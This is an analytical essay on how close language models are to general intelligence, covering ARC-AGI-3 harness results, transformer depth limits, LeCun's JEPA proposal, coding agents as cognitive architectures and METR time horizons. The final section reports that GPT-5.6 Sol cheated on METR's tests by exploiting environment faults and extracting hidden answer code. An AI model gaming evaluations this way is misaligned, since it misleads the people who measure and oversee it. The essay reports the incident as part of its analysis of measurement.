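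Costs fell quickly too. ARC Prize estimated that o3's best score had cost about $4,500 per puzzle, and in December 2025 it verified a slightly higher score for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that one system could be more than 1,000 times as efficient as another with similar accuracy.

The games are much more expensive. Astra's run, which scored 62.7%, cost $26,098. Only 110 of the 135 games are outside the public set, so this comes to at least $237 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

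In November 2026, ARC Prize listed three more models close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3: Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%), Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%). The listing has no column for the harness, so it isn't clear which of Astra's two scores to compare these with. Some models that nearly match them on the grid puzzles do very badly on the games. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Whatever raised its grid scores evidently didn't give it a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

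### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on the same unpublished games, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces older material with a summary when the session grows too long (compaction).

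| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain probably came from better handling of the game's history. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

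OpenAI had explained in July why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than about 42 frames. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

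Astra's parameters are the same in both harnesses, and the adapter contains nothing about the games, so the ability to work out what a key does or which arrangement wins must belong to the network. But the network couldn't use this ability reliably without help in keeping track of what it had found out. That help is relevant to the test, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the capabilities that the new games were meant to require. The 99.9% is therefore a score for a network with a memory system. Comparing it with a person's score is reasonable if the aim is to evaluate the whole system, since people also use their memories when they play.

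A harness can also contain the solution. ARC Prize and researchers at Duke University found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, the people who wrote the harness had done the learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, if testers report them along with the cost.

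By that standard the adapter is legitimate. The documented difference in the ARC-AGI-3 result is in how the system manages its memory. This doesn't fit the warnings, reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% officially. This suggests that older models also had more ability than the official scores showed, but the figure is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs an independent check.

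### Can interpolation explain the result?

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Many sceptics say that language models only interpolate, or fill in answers between examples they have seen. If those examples are answers, interpolation can't explain this result, because nobody had published the games and they gave no instructions that Astra could match with familiar text.

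Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It made up a shorthand for each game, recording for example that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. This looks like building and correcting a world model, but ARC Prize didn't test whether changing the notes would change Astra's moves. Li and colleagues did that kind of test on Othello-GPT by changing its internal representation of the board.

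Sceptics could mean something broader by interpolation, which is that the model has trained on so many similar games that a new one falls between them, and it retrieves a strategy instead of an answer. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how developers could produce this. A model generates similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which saw the grids only as numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses these colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither them nor ARC. This shows that the model knew the format, but it could have learned that from public puzzles, so it doesn't show how much the model had trained on similar ones.

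The evidence about practice is better for Claude Opus 5, whose developers could have prepared for ARC-AGI-3 because the format was already public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of this genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead attributed the improvement to stronger reasoning. Both explanations could be right, since practice on one kind of game may mainly improve reasoning about that kind.

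Practice matters because the ARC-AGI-3 score counts the moves a system makes after a game begins, but not what it learned beforehand, which is most of what Chollet's formula divides by. If Astra had trained on a million similar games, the same moves would earn the same score, but its intelligence under the 2019 definition would be far lower. Human players have also practised, often on video games, but not on millions of them. Astra therefore learns more efficiently than people within a game, but whether it does so overall is unknown.

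Search explains success on the games less well than it explained success on the grids. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of operations that people had written in advance. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that o3 had also succeeded by using a lot of computing to try a great many combinations, which wouldn't work where nobody can test solutions in advance. In ARC-AGI-3, trying out moves lowers the score. A system can still search in its reasoning without penalty, but it first has to work out the rules of the game to know what each imagined move would do. A Soar agent searches in the same sense when it imagines moving a block, and we would normally call that planning.

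The evidence best fits real learning of new tasks, though within a narrow format and after an unknown amount of practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize also concedes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Astra's learning is also temporary, because its parameters don't change as it plays.

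The best test of whether the ability transfers is a new format that developers haven't yet had time to prepare for. GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered both kinds of grid puzzle but scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. This suggests poor transfer, although the harness accounted for part of the low score. However, systems have caught up faster with each new version of the benchmark. They took five years to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months at most to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and six months to go from under 1% to over 60% on ARC-AGI-3. This could mean that the models learn new kinds of task more easily, or that their developers have become better at training them for a benchmark.

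### What Chollet and ARC Prize now say

Chollet used to be one of the best-known critics of language models as a route to AGI. In a 2024 interview, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). Scores rose rapidly within six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet now thinks progress is twice as fast as he expected and has brought forward his forecast for AGI. He did what Gilestro asked of sceptics, which was to name a test in advance and change their minds if a machine passed it.

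ARC Prize also admits that it wrongly expected systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. It found that once a leading model understands the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no single family of games can establish that. It also thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

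In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees that the result doesn't prove AGI and expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also feels vindicated, because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and Astra's notes look like one. He says the key question is how robust this ability is.

ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Until now its rule has been "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a failure pointed to something ordinary people could do and machines couldn't. Most people would fail a test of innovation, so a machine's failure on one would be much weaker evidence of how far it is from human-level intelligence.

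## Which parts of a mind do language models lack, and can they be added?

GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software around it kept more of its reasoning from one move to the next, so such software can supply something a network lacks. The parts of a mind that researchers who study cognitive architectures most often call necessary are working memory, a lasting memory of events, learning during use, planning with a world model, and control over one's own processing. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models lack persistent memory, structured reasoning and agency because of their design. It calls these limits "architectural, not parametric" and concludes that neither larger models nor more post-training will remove them.

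Working memory is a good place to test this claim, because mathematicians have proved results about what a transformer's design allows.

### Working memory and fixed depth

A transformer has plenty of storage because attention can reach every earlier position, but it is restricted in how it uses intermediate results. Information only moves up through the layers, so layer 41 can use a result that first appears in layer 40, but layer 39 can't. A longer input allows more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many can run in sequence, each using the previous one's result. Writing a token lets the model continue past this limit, because it processes the new token starting from the first layer.

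Tracking a series of swaps shows why this matters. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. If Ann swaps with Ben and then Ben swaps with Cal, Ann ends up in room 2, Ben in 3 and Cal in 1. The same two swaps in the opposite order put Ann in 3, Ben in 1 and Cal in 2. So a solver can't work out where everyone is just by counting how often each pair has swapped.

The obvious method takes one step per swap. A faster one combines neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, all at the same time, then combines those rearrangements in pairs, and so on:

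rounds needed = log₂(number of swaps), rounded up

The combined effect of 1,000 swaps can be found in ten rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that language models trained on such problems learn something very close to this method. Some first narrow down the possible answers by working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

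The number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, even if each stage gets wider as the input grows. Tracking swaps among five or more people is almost certainly outside this class, though the proof depends on an unproved conjecture that most specialists believe. A circuit with a fixed number of stages can track swaps among four or fewer people.

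*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves a similar limit for state-space models, a rival design that appears to carry a state from token to token. Older recurrent networks can express the solution because they feed their own results back in at every step, a loop that a transformer lacks within a single pass.

This limit doesn't explain most everyday failures well. Llama3-70B has 80 layers, and ten rounds of pairing are enough to combine 1,000 swaps. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B to track rearrangements of five items without visible reasoning. With only two rearrangements, it was right 3 times out of 100, usually because it answered by copying the latest one. Combining two rearrangements takes one round, so the model can't have run out of layers.

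### Written steps as a loop

A chain of thought supplies the missing loop. The model can write down everyone's room after each swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, a calculation small enough for a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
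|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite automaton can, including swaps among five people |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and updates its state after each symbol it reads. Five people can occupy five rooms, one to a room, in 120 ways, so an automaton that tracks their swaps needs 120 states. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can simulate any computer program if its chain of thought has no length limit.

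The proofs for longer chains assume an idealised transformer, with attention that picks out its targets exactly and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

Writing out the steps also helped a real model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose score on two rearrangements rose from 3 to 96 out of 100. It made no mistakes in the tests with 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements. However, it wrote about 240 tokens per rearrangement, and with 256 rearrangements it got the whole sequence right in only one test out of four.

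Lee then gave stronger models documents that listed 1,000 room swaps among five people. In a second version of the test, each model only had to report who swapped in each line, and a small program kept track of the rooms. The table gives the number of documents, out of five, for which a model got every room right.

| Model | Reasoning alone | With a program to track the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
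| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 5 |

The program also reduced Sonnet's typical time per document from 136 seconds to 10. For this task, a very simple harness can replace the missing part of working memory. Five documents are too few to rank the models, and the paper is by a single author at a company, but the difference between zero and five is large enough to take seriously.

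The documents were also unusually regular, with every line in the same form, so a text-matching rule and a program solved all of them without a language model. When Lee tried 500 comments from software projects, written in ordinary prose, a model adapted for the purpose identified the recorded change 69% of the time, compared with 61% for guesses based on how common each value was. An external working memory helps only if somebody has decided what it should store and the model can recognise each change.

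### Expressing a method and learning it

Merrill and Sabharwal's results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study what a transformer can learn from short examples and then do correctly on much longer ones. They prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking position, an idealised learner is guaranteed to do this only for problems in TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover swaps among five people.

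One obstacle is finding the latest of many similar entries. If a chain of thought has recorded Ann's room 50 times, the network has to pick out the last record, and a method learned on short chains may not work on long ones. Kraus and colleagues suggest recording each change instead of the current state. If a lamp starts off and its log has two entries for "off to on" and one for "on to off", the lamp must now be on, because it has gone on once more than it has gone off. The network only has to count entries, which carries over more easily to longer chains. They also give each item a unique label. They prove that, with both changes and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any computer program at any length.

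In the experiments, small transformers trained with an ordinary chain of thought failed on longer lists of permutations. The new formats helped these models, and also helped larger pretrained models when the prompt included them.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found a more encouraging result on a related problem. It identified a small circuit that combines the latest input with the previous state and hardly changes from step to step. The networks also performed well on some inputs unlike those in training. This is compatible with the result from Kraus and colleagues, which only rules out a guarantee for every length.

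Fixed depth is the clearest architectural limit, but models can get past it by writing out intermediate steps, with no change to their layers. Whether a particular model does this reliably depends on its training, which is evidence against Qureshi and colleagues' claim that post-training can't make up for the architecture.

### Control over one's own processing

A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, whether it is completing a cliché or answering a hard question. It can do more computation only by writing more tokens, which it learns to do in training. Sonnet 5.5 did this sensibly in Lee's test, writing about 30 tokens of reasoning per swap whether there were 100 swaps or 1,000. Nemotron-3-Ultra used up its limit of 32,768 tokens on every long document without giving an answer. Qwen3.5-397B answered that everyone was in the room they had started in. When a Soar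 agent's knowledge doesn't settle what to do next, the agent reaches an impasse and automatically starts trying to resolve it, but nothing in a transformer's design makes it do the same.

A harness can take over some of this control. In the Tree of Thoughts method, software prompts the model for several partial solutions, has it evaluate them, and goes back to an earlier point when none looks promising. Qureshi and colleagues report that this raised GPT-4's success on one puzzle from 4% with ordinary chain of thought to 74%. They regard such methods as transitional, but both methods used the same network, so it already had most of the ability the puzzle needed.

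Software can also monitor a model for errors. Lee trained a small classifier to read each rearrangement from a model's internal activity, and added a rule that kept several possibilities open when the classifier's two best guesses had similar scores. In a replay of 24 errors, the rule caught all of them, but it also left between 74% and 99.7% of the positions in long inputs marked as uncertain. It missed another error, found later, because the classifier's score was confident. Neither the network nor this harness can yet reliably detect its own errors.

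### LeCun's design

Planning requires a world model, and transformers have partial ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan a rhyme before it began the line. A harness lets a model try an action and see the result, or write a program that simulates the results. Long plans are still a weakness, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, which says leading models are improving at long tasks with many steps but often aren't reliable. Yann LeCun thinks this calls for a different design. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes six modules:

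- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- **The world model** fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from possible actions.
- **The cost module** gives a single number for how bad a state is. One part is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or low energy. The other, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort.
- **The actor** proposes sequences of actions.
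- **Short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states, with their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. The configurator sets the cost module to give a low cost to states where the cup is in the robot's hand. The actor proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts where they would lead, and the cost module evaluates the predicted states. Because every module is differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change in any movement would change the predicted cost, and it uses this to improve the whole series before moving. It then makes the first movement, observes the result and repeats the process. Engineers have controlled machines in a similar way for decades, but usually with a model they wrote by hand.

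The design also learns by prediction, but it doesn't predict raw data. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees beside the road. A system that predicts the next frame of a video has to account for the leaves. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) turns both the present, x, and the future, y, into abstract representations, and predicts one from the other:

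error = distance between Predict(Encode(x), z) and Encode(y)

Here z stands for whatever x leaves undecided, such as which way a car will turn. Varying z gives a range of possible futures. An encoder that gave the same output for everything would make the error zero while preserving no information about x or y. Training therefore also rewards representations that preserve as much of that information as possible, and it limits how much z can carry so that the model can't get the answer from z instead of predicting it from x.

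LeCun wants to stack several JEPAs to plan on different timescales. A cook making crêpes can predict that mixing the batter comes before frying, but can predict the ladle's exact path only a moment ahead. The upper level would set subgoals, and the lower level would find movements that achieve them.

LeCun's proposal doesn't solve the control problem either. He calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and says he hasn't specified how it would divide a task into subgoals. He also describes the short-term memory as somewhat fuzzy.

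### Results since 2022

Researchers have built and tested parts of the design, mostly the world model. The Transformer article reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before. VL-JEPA, a December 2025 model for images and text, reportedly matched the best slightly larger models on visual tasks with about a third of the decoding operations (LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*). This result shows a gain in efficiency but provides little evidence about planning.

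In May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a proof about a version called LeJEPA. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the proof shows when the learned representation will match the true variables behind the data, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. Among the kinds of world the proof considers, the match is guaranteed only if those variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The data must also cover the possible states fairly evenly. When both conditions hold, planning with the learned representation gives the same actions as planning with the true variables.

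The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, it never accounted for more than 50%. Similarly, the taxi networks trained on next-token prediction learned a much better map from random walks than from shortest routes. Predicting representations instead of tokens evidently doesn't remove the dependence on varied data. Tech Times also reports that a second paper from LeCun's group found current implementations brittle.

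LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. LeMagIT noted that the company then had no product or research result in its own name. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product within months (Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In September, one of its vice-presidents still described the company as being in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Published results so far support JEPA as a way to learn representations, but nobody has shown the six modules working together.

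### The case for scaling and post-training

Many researchers expect larger models and more training to supply the same functions without a new design. Their main argument is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using a lot of computation have usually beaten attempts to build in human ways of thinking. The Transformer article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and suggests that language models may reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

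Evidence from inside the models gives this view some support. Claude's internal workspace developed in pretraining, though no engineer designed it. Reinforcement learning taught models to write long chains of thought, which removed the limit of fixed depth. LeCun wrote in 2022 that giving such models a goal dynamically was "essentially impossible", but people now give coding agents a new goal with every request. He could reply that a request in the input isn't a cost function the system minimises when it plans. This difference in mechanism is real, but users may never notice it if the agent does what they ask.

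World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) also challenges his objection to generating raw video. It announces a transformer that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes and, by the company's own account, performs better with more computing. However, generating a convincing view of a room is a different task from choosing what to do in it.

However, enlarging a network doesn't change the fact that its parameters are fixed, so scaling alone doesn't obviously lead to lasting learning. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, is optimistic about their reasoning but says they still lack the ability to learn from experience (The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

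### A coding agent as a cognitive architecture

A third approach leaves the language model as it is and builds the missing parts around it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems in terms taken from Soar and similar programs. Its framework, CoALA, has a working memory and the same three long-term memories as Soar: episodic (past events), semantic (facts) and procedural (skills). An agent's skills are stored partly in the model's parameters and partly in the agent's code. An agent can reason, retrieve from long-term memory, learn by writing to it, or act on the outside world. In each cycle it proposes actions, may evaluate them, selects one and carries it out.

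CoALA is older than today's coding agents but describes them well. Suppose a user asks an agent why an online shop sometimes prints the wrong date on orders.

1. The harness puts the request, the project's instruction file and a list of tools into the model's input. The input acts as working memory, and the instruction file is part of semantic memory.
2. The model writes that time zones may be to blame and proposes a search for the code that sets the date. This is reasoning, followed by a proposed action.
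3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the input, so the agent has acted on its environment and observed the outcome.
4. The model asks for its notes from earlier sessions and finds that the shop moved to a server in another country last month. It has retrieved an event from episodic memory.
5. It writes a test that places an order just before midnight. The test fails, which supports the explanation.
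6. It changes the code and runs all the tests. One of them now fails, so it revises the change in another cycle.
7. It adds a note that the shop must store all times in universal time, and saves its test for later use. The note goes into semantic memory and the test into procedural memory.

Soar would go through a similar cycle, but its fixed decision procedure would select each action, while the coding agent mostly relies on the model to choose. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA also has no formal equivalent of chunking, Soar's automatic way of turning solved problems into lasting rules. The agent learns only if the model writes a note, either unprompted or because the harness tells it to, and the note helps only if something brings it back into the input at the right time.

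### Lasting memory and learning during use

Sumers and colleagues call language models "stateless" because a model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. Saved files fix the most obvious part of this, but deciding how to maintain them is harder. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for naming episodic and semantic memory without giving them different rules. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit. An agent that treats both alike will either keep too much or lose things it needs.

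Language models learn during a session, as GPT-4 did with base-nine addition and Astra with unfamiliar games, but they keep what they learn only while the text containing it remains in their context. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, describes this limit as a basic difference from animals, which learn on many timescales from seconds to years. Language models have only two, a long and expensive training phase and a fast phase of use that doesn't change their parameters.

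Developers could keep training a model on its daily work, but the same parameters store many skills, so a change that helps with one can damage others. Fellous and colleagues say attempts at such continual learning have degraded what models learned in their initial training. People add to their memories every day with little damage to old ones, and sleep seems to help. Calling this gap "architectural" is misleading, because small updates to a transformer's parameters are technically easy and training consists entirely of them. Developers lack a way to choose updates that preserve earlier learning.

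An agent can also learn a skill without changing its parameters. Sumers and colleagues describe Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saved programs for skills it had learned and reused them later. Saving a program resembles chunking more than writing a note does, because the program carries out the skill itself. This method works for skills the agent can express as code.

### Is external memory a component or a substitute?

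If an agent's notes do everything that built-in memory would, it makes no practical difference whether we call them a substitute. But the notes may do less, and a single-session test can't show this. A test would have to give an agent several weeks of work on one project, then compare it with a new copy of the same agent. Since the parameters stay fixed, any advantage of the experienced agent must come from its files. The progress of people who joined the project at the same time would show how much a few weeks of experience can help.

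Retention would be the simplest thing to measure. In the fourth week, testers could give the agent a task that depends on something from the first week, described in different words and without a reminder. A person may recognise the situation at once, but an agent has to retrieve the right note, which is difficult if the new problem doesn't resemble the note's wording. Testers should also check whether the agent still follows an old note that later events have made wrong.

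A test of transfer would move the agent to a second project with different code but some of the same underlying problems. An agent that had learned only where things were in the first project would do no better than a new copy. One that had learned which kinds of change tend to cause trouble should make fewer mistakes. The number of steps the agent takes on familiar kinds of problem also matters. Soar needs fewer steps once it has formed a chunk, whereas an agent with notes must find and reread them each time, so it may stay accurate without getting faster.

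An agent that relies on notes could pass the retention test and still fail on transfer. Fellous and colleagues describe human expertise as relying on both declarative memory, for things people can state, and procedural memory, for skills they perform without thinking about them. Written notes are a good replacement for declarative memory. But an experienced programmer's sense that a piece of code looks risky may be impossible to write down, and if so, an agent could acquire it only by changing its parameters. The agent's parameters may already contain something similar learned from millions of other projects, in which case it would have less to learn on the job than a person does.

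## How close are current models under different standards of general intelligence?

Some definitions of general intelligence make the verdict on a coding agent depend on whether it remembers through its parameters or its notes, while others treat the two as equivalent. By some older definitions, AI systems reached AGI years ago, while by others they still lack essential faculties, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that language models became general when they mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, so he and Agüera y Arcas could disagree about whether current models are AGI even if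 they agreed about everything those models do.

How general a system is and how well it performs are separate questions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, Levels of AGI, rates systems on both scales and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes, grades autonomy separately. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that the framework placed the leading language models of its time at "Emerging AGI" and no deployed system at the next level, "Competent AGI". The framework describes what future tests should be like but contains no tests, so updating that rating requires some other measure.

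### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that gave brilliant advice but needed constant supervision might meet the looser definition but not the charter's.

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work depends on how we measure work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that desk work takes up 45% of working hours and earns 60% of wages. A system that outperforms people at all desk work and nothing else would be AGI if we count wages, but not if we count hours. The total also changes as machines improve. When a machine does a job cheaply, the price of that job usually falls, and the job may then make up a smaller share of economically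 valuable work.

On a plain reading, current language models don't meet the charter's definition, because much paid work is physical and the charter doesn't exempt it. For specialised desk work, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12% on a benchmark covering 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel work for SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, and they wanted a test that would be hard for the best models, so the 12% is weak evidence of what share of ordinary work a model could do.

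*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects economic standards because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can also be very valuable. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered one such standard, which would count a system as AGI once it can generate $100 billion in profit. OpenAI may now care less about the definition. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles put less emphasis on AGI than its 2018 charter did.

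### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It published the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and describes the current version in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the length of some tasks in other ways.
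2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task.

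In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists METR's estimated time horizons as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons there grew similarly but differed in length, and METR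 expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures depended partly on the kind of task.

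In 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

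Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested it before its June release, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. So even a measure based on performance can depend heavily on how a model reached its result.

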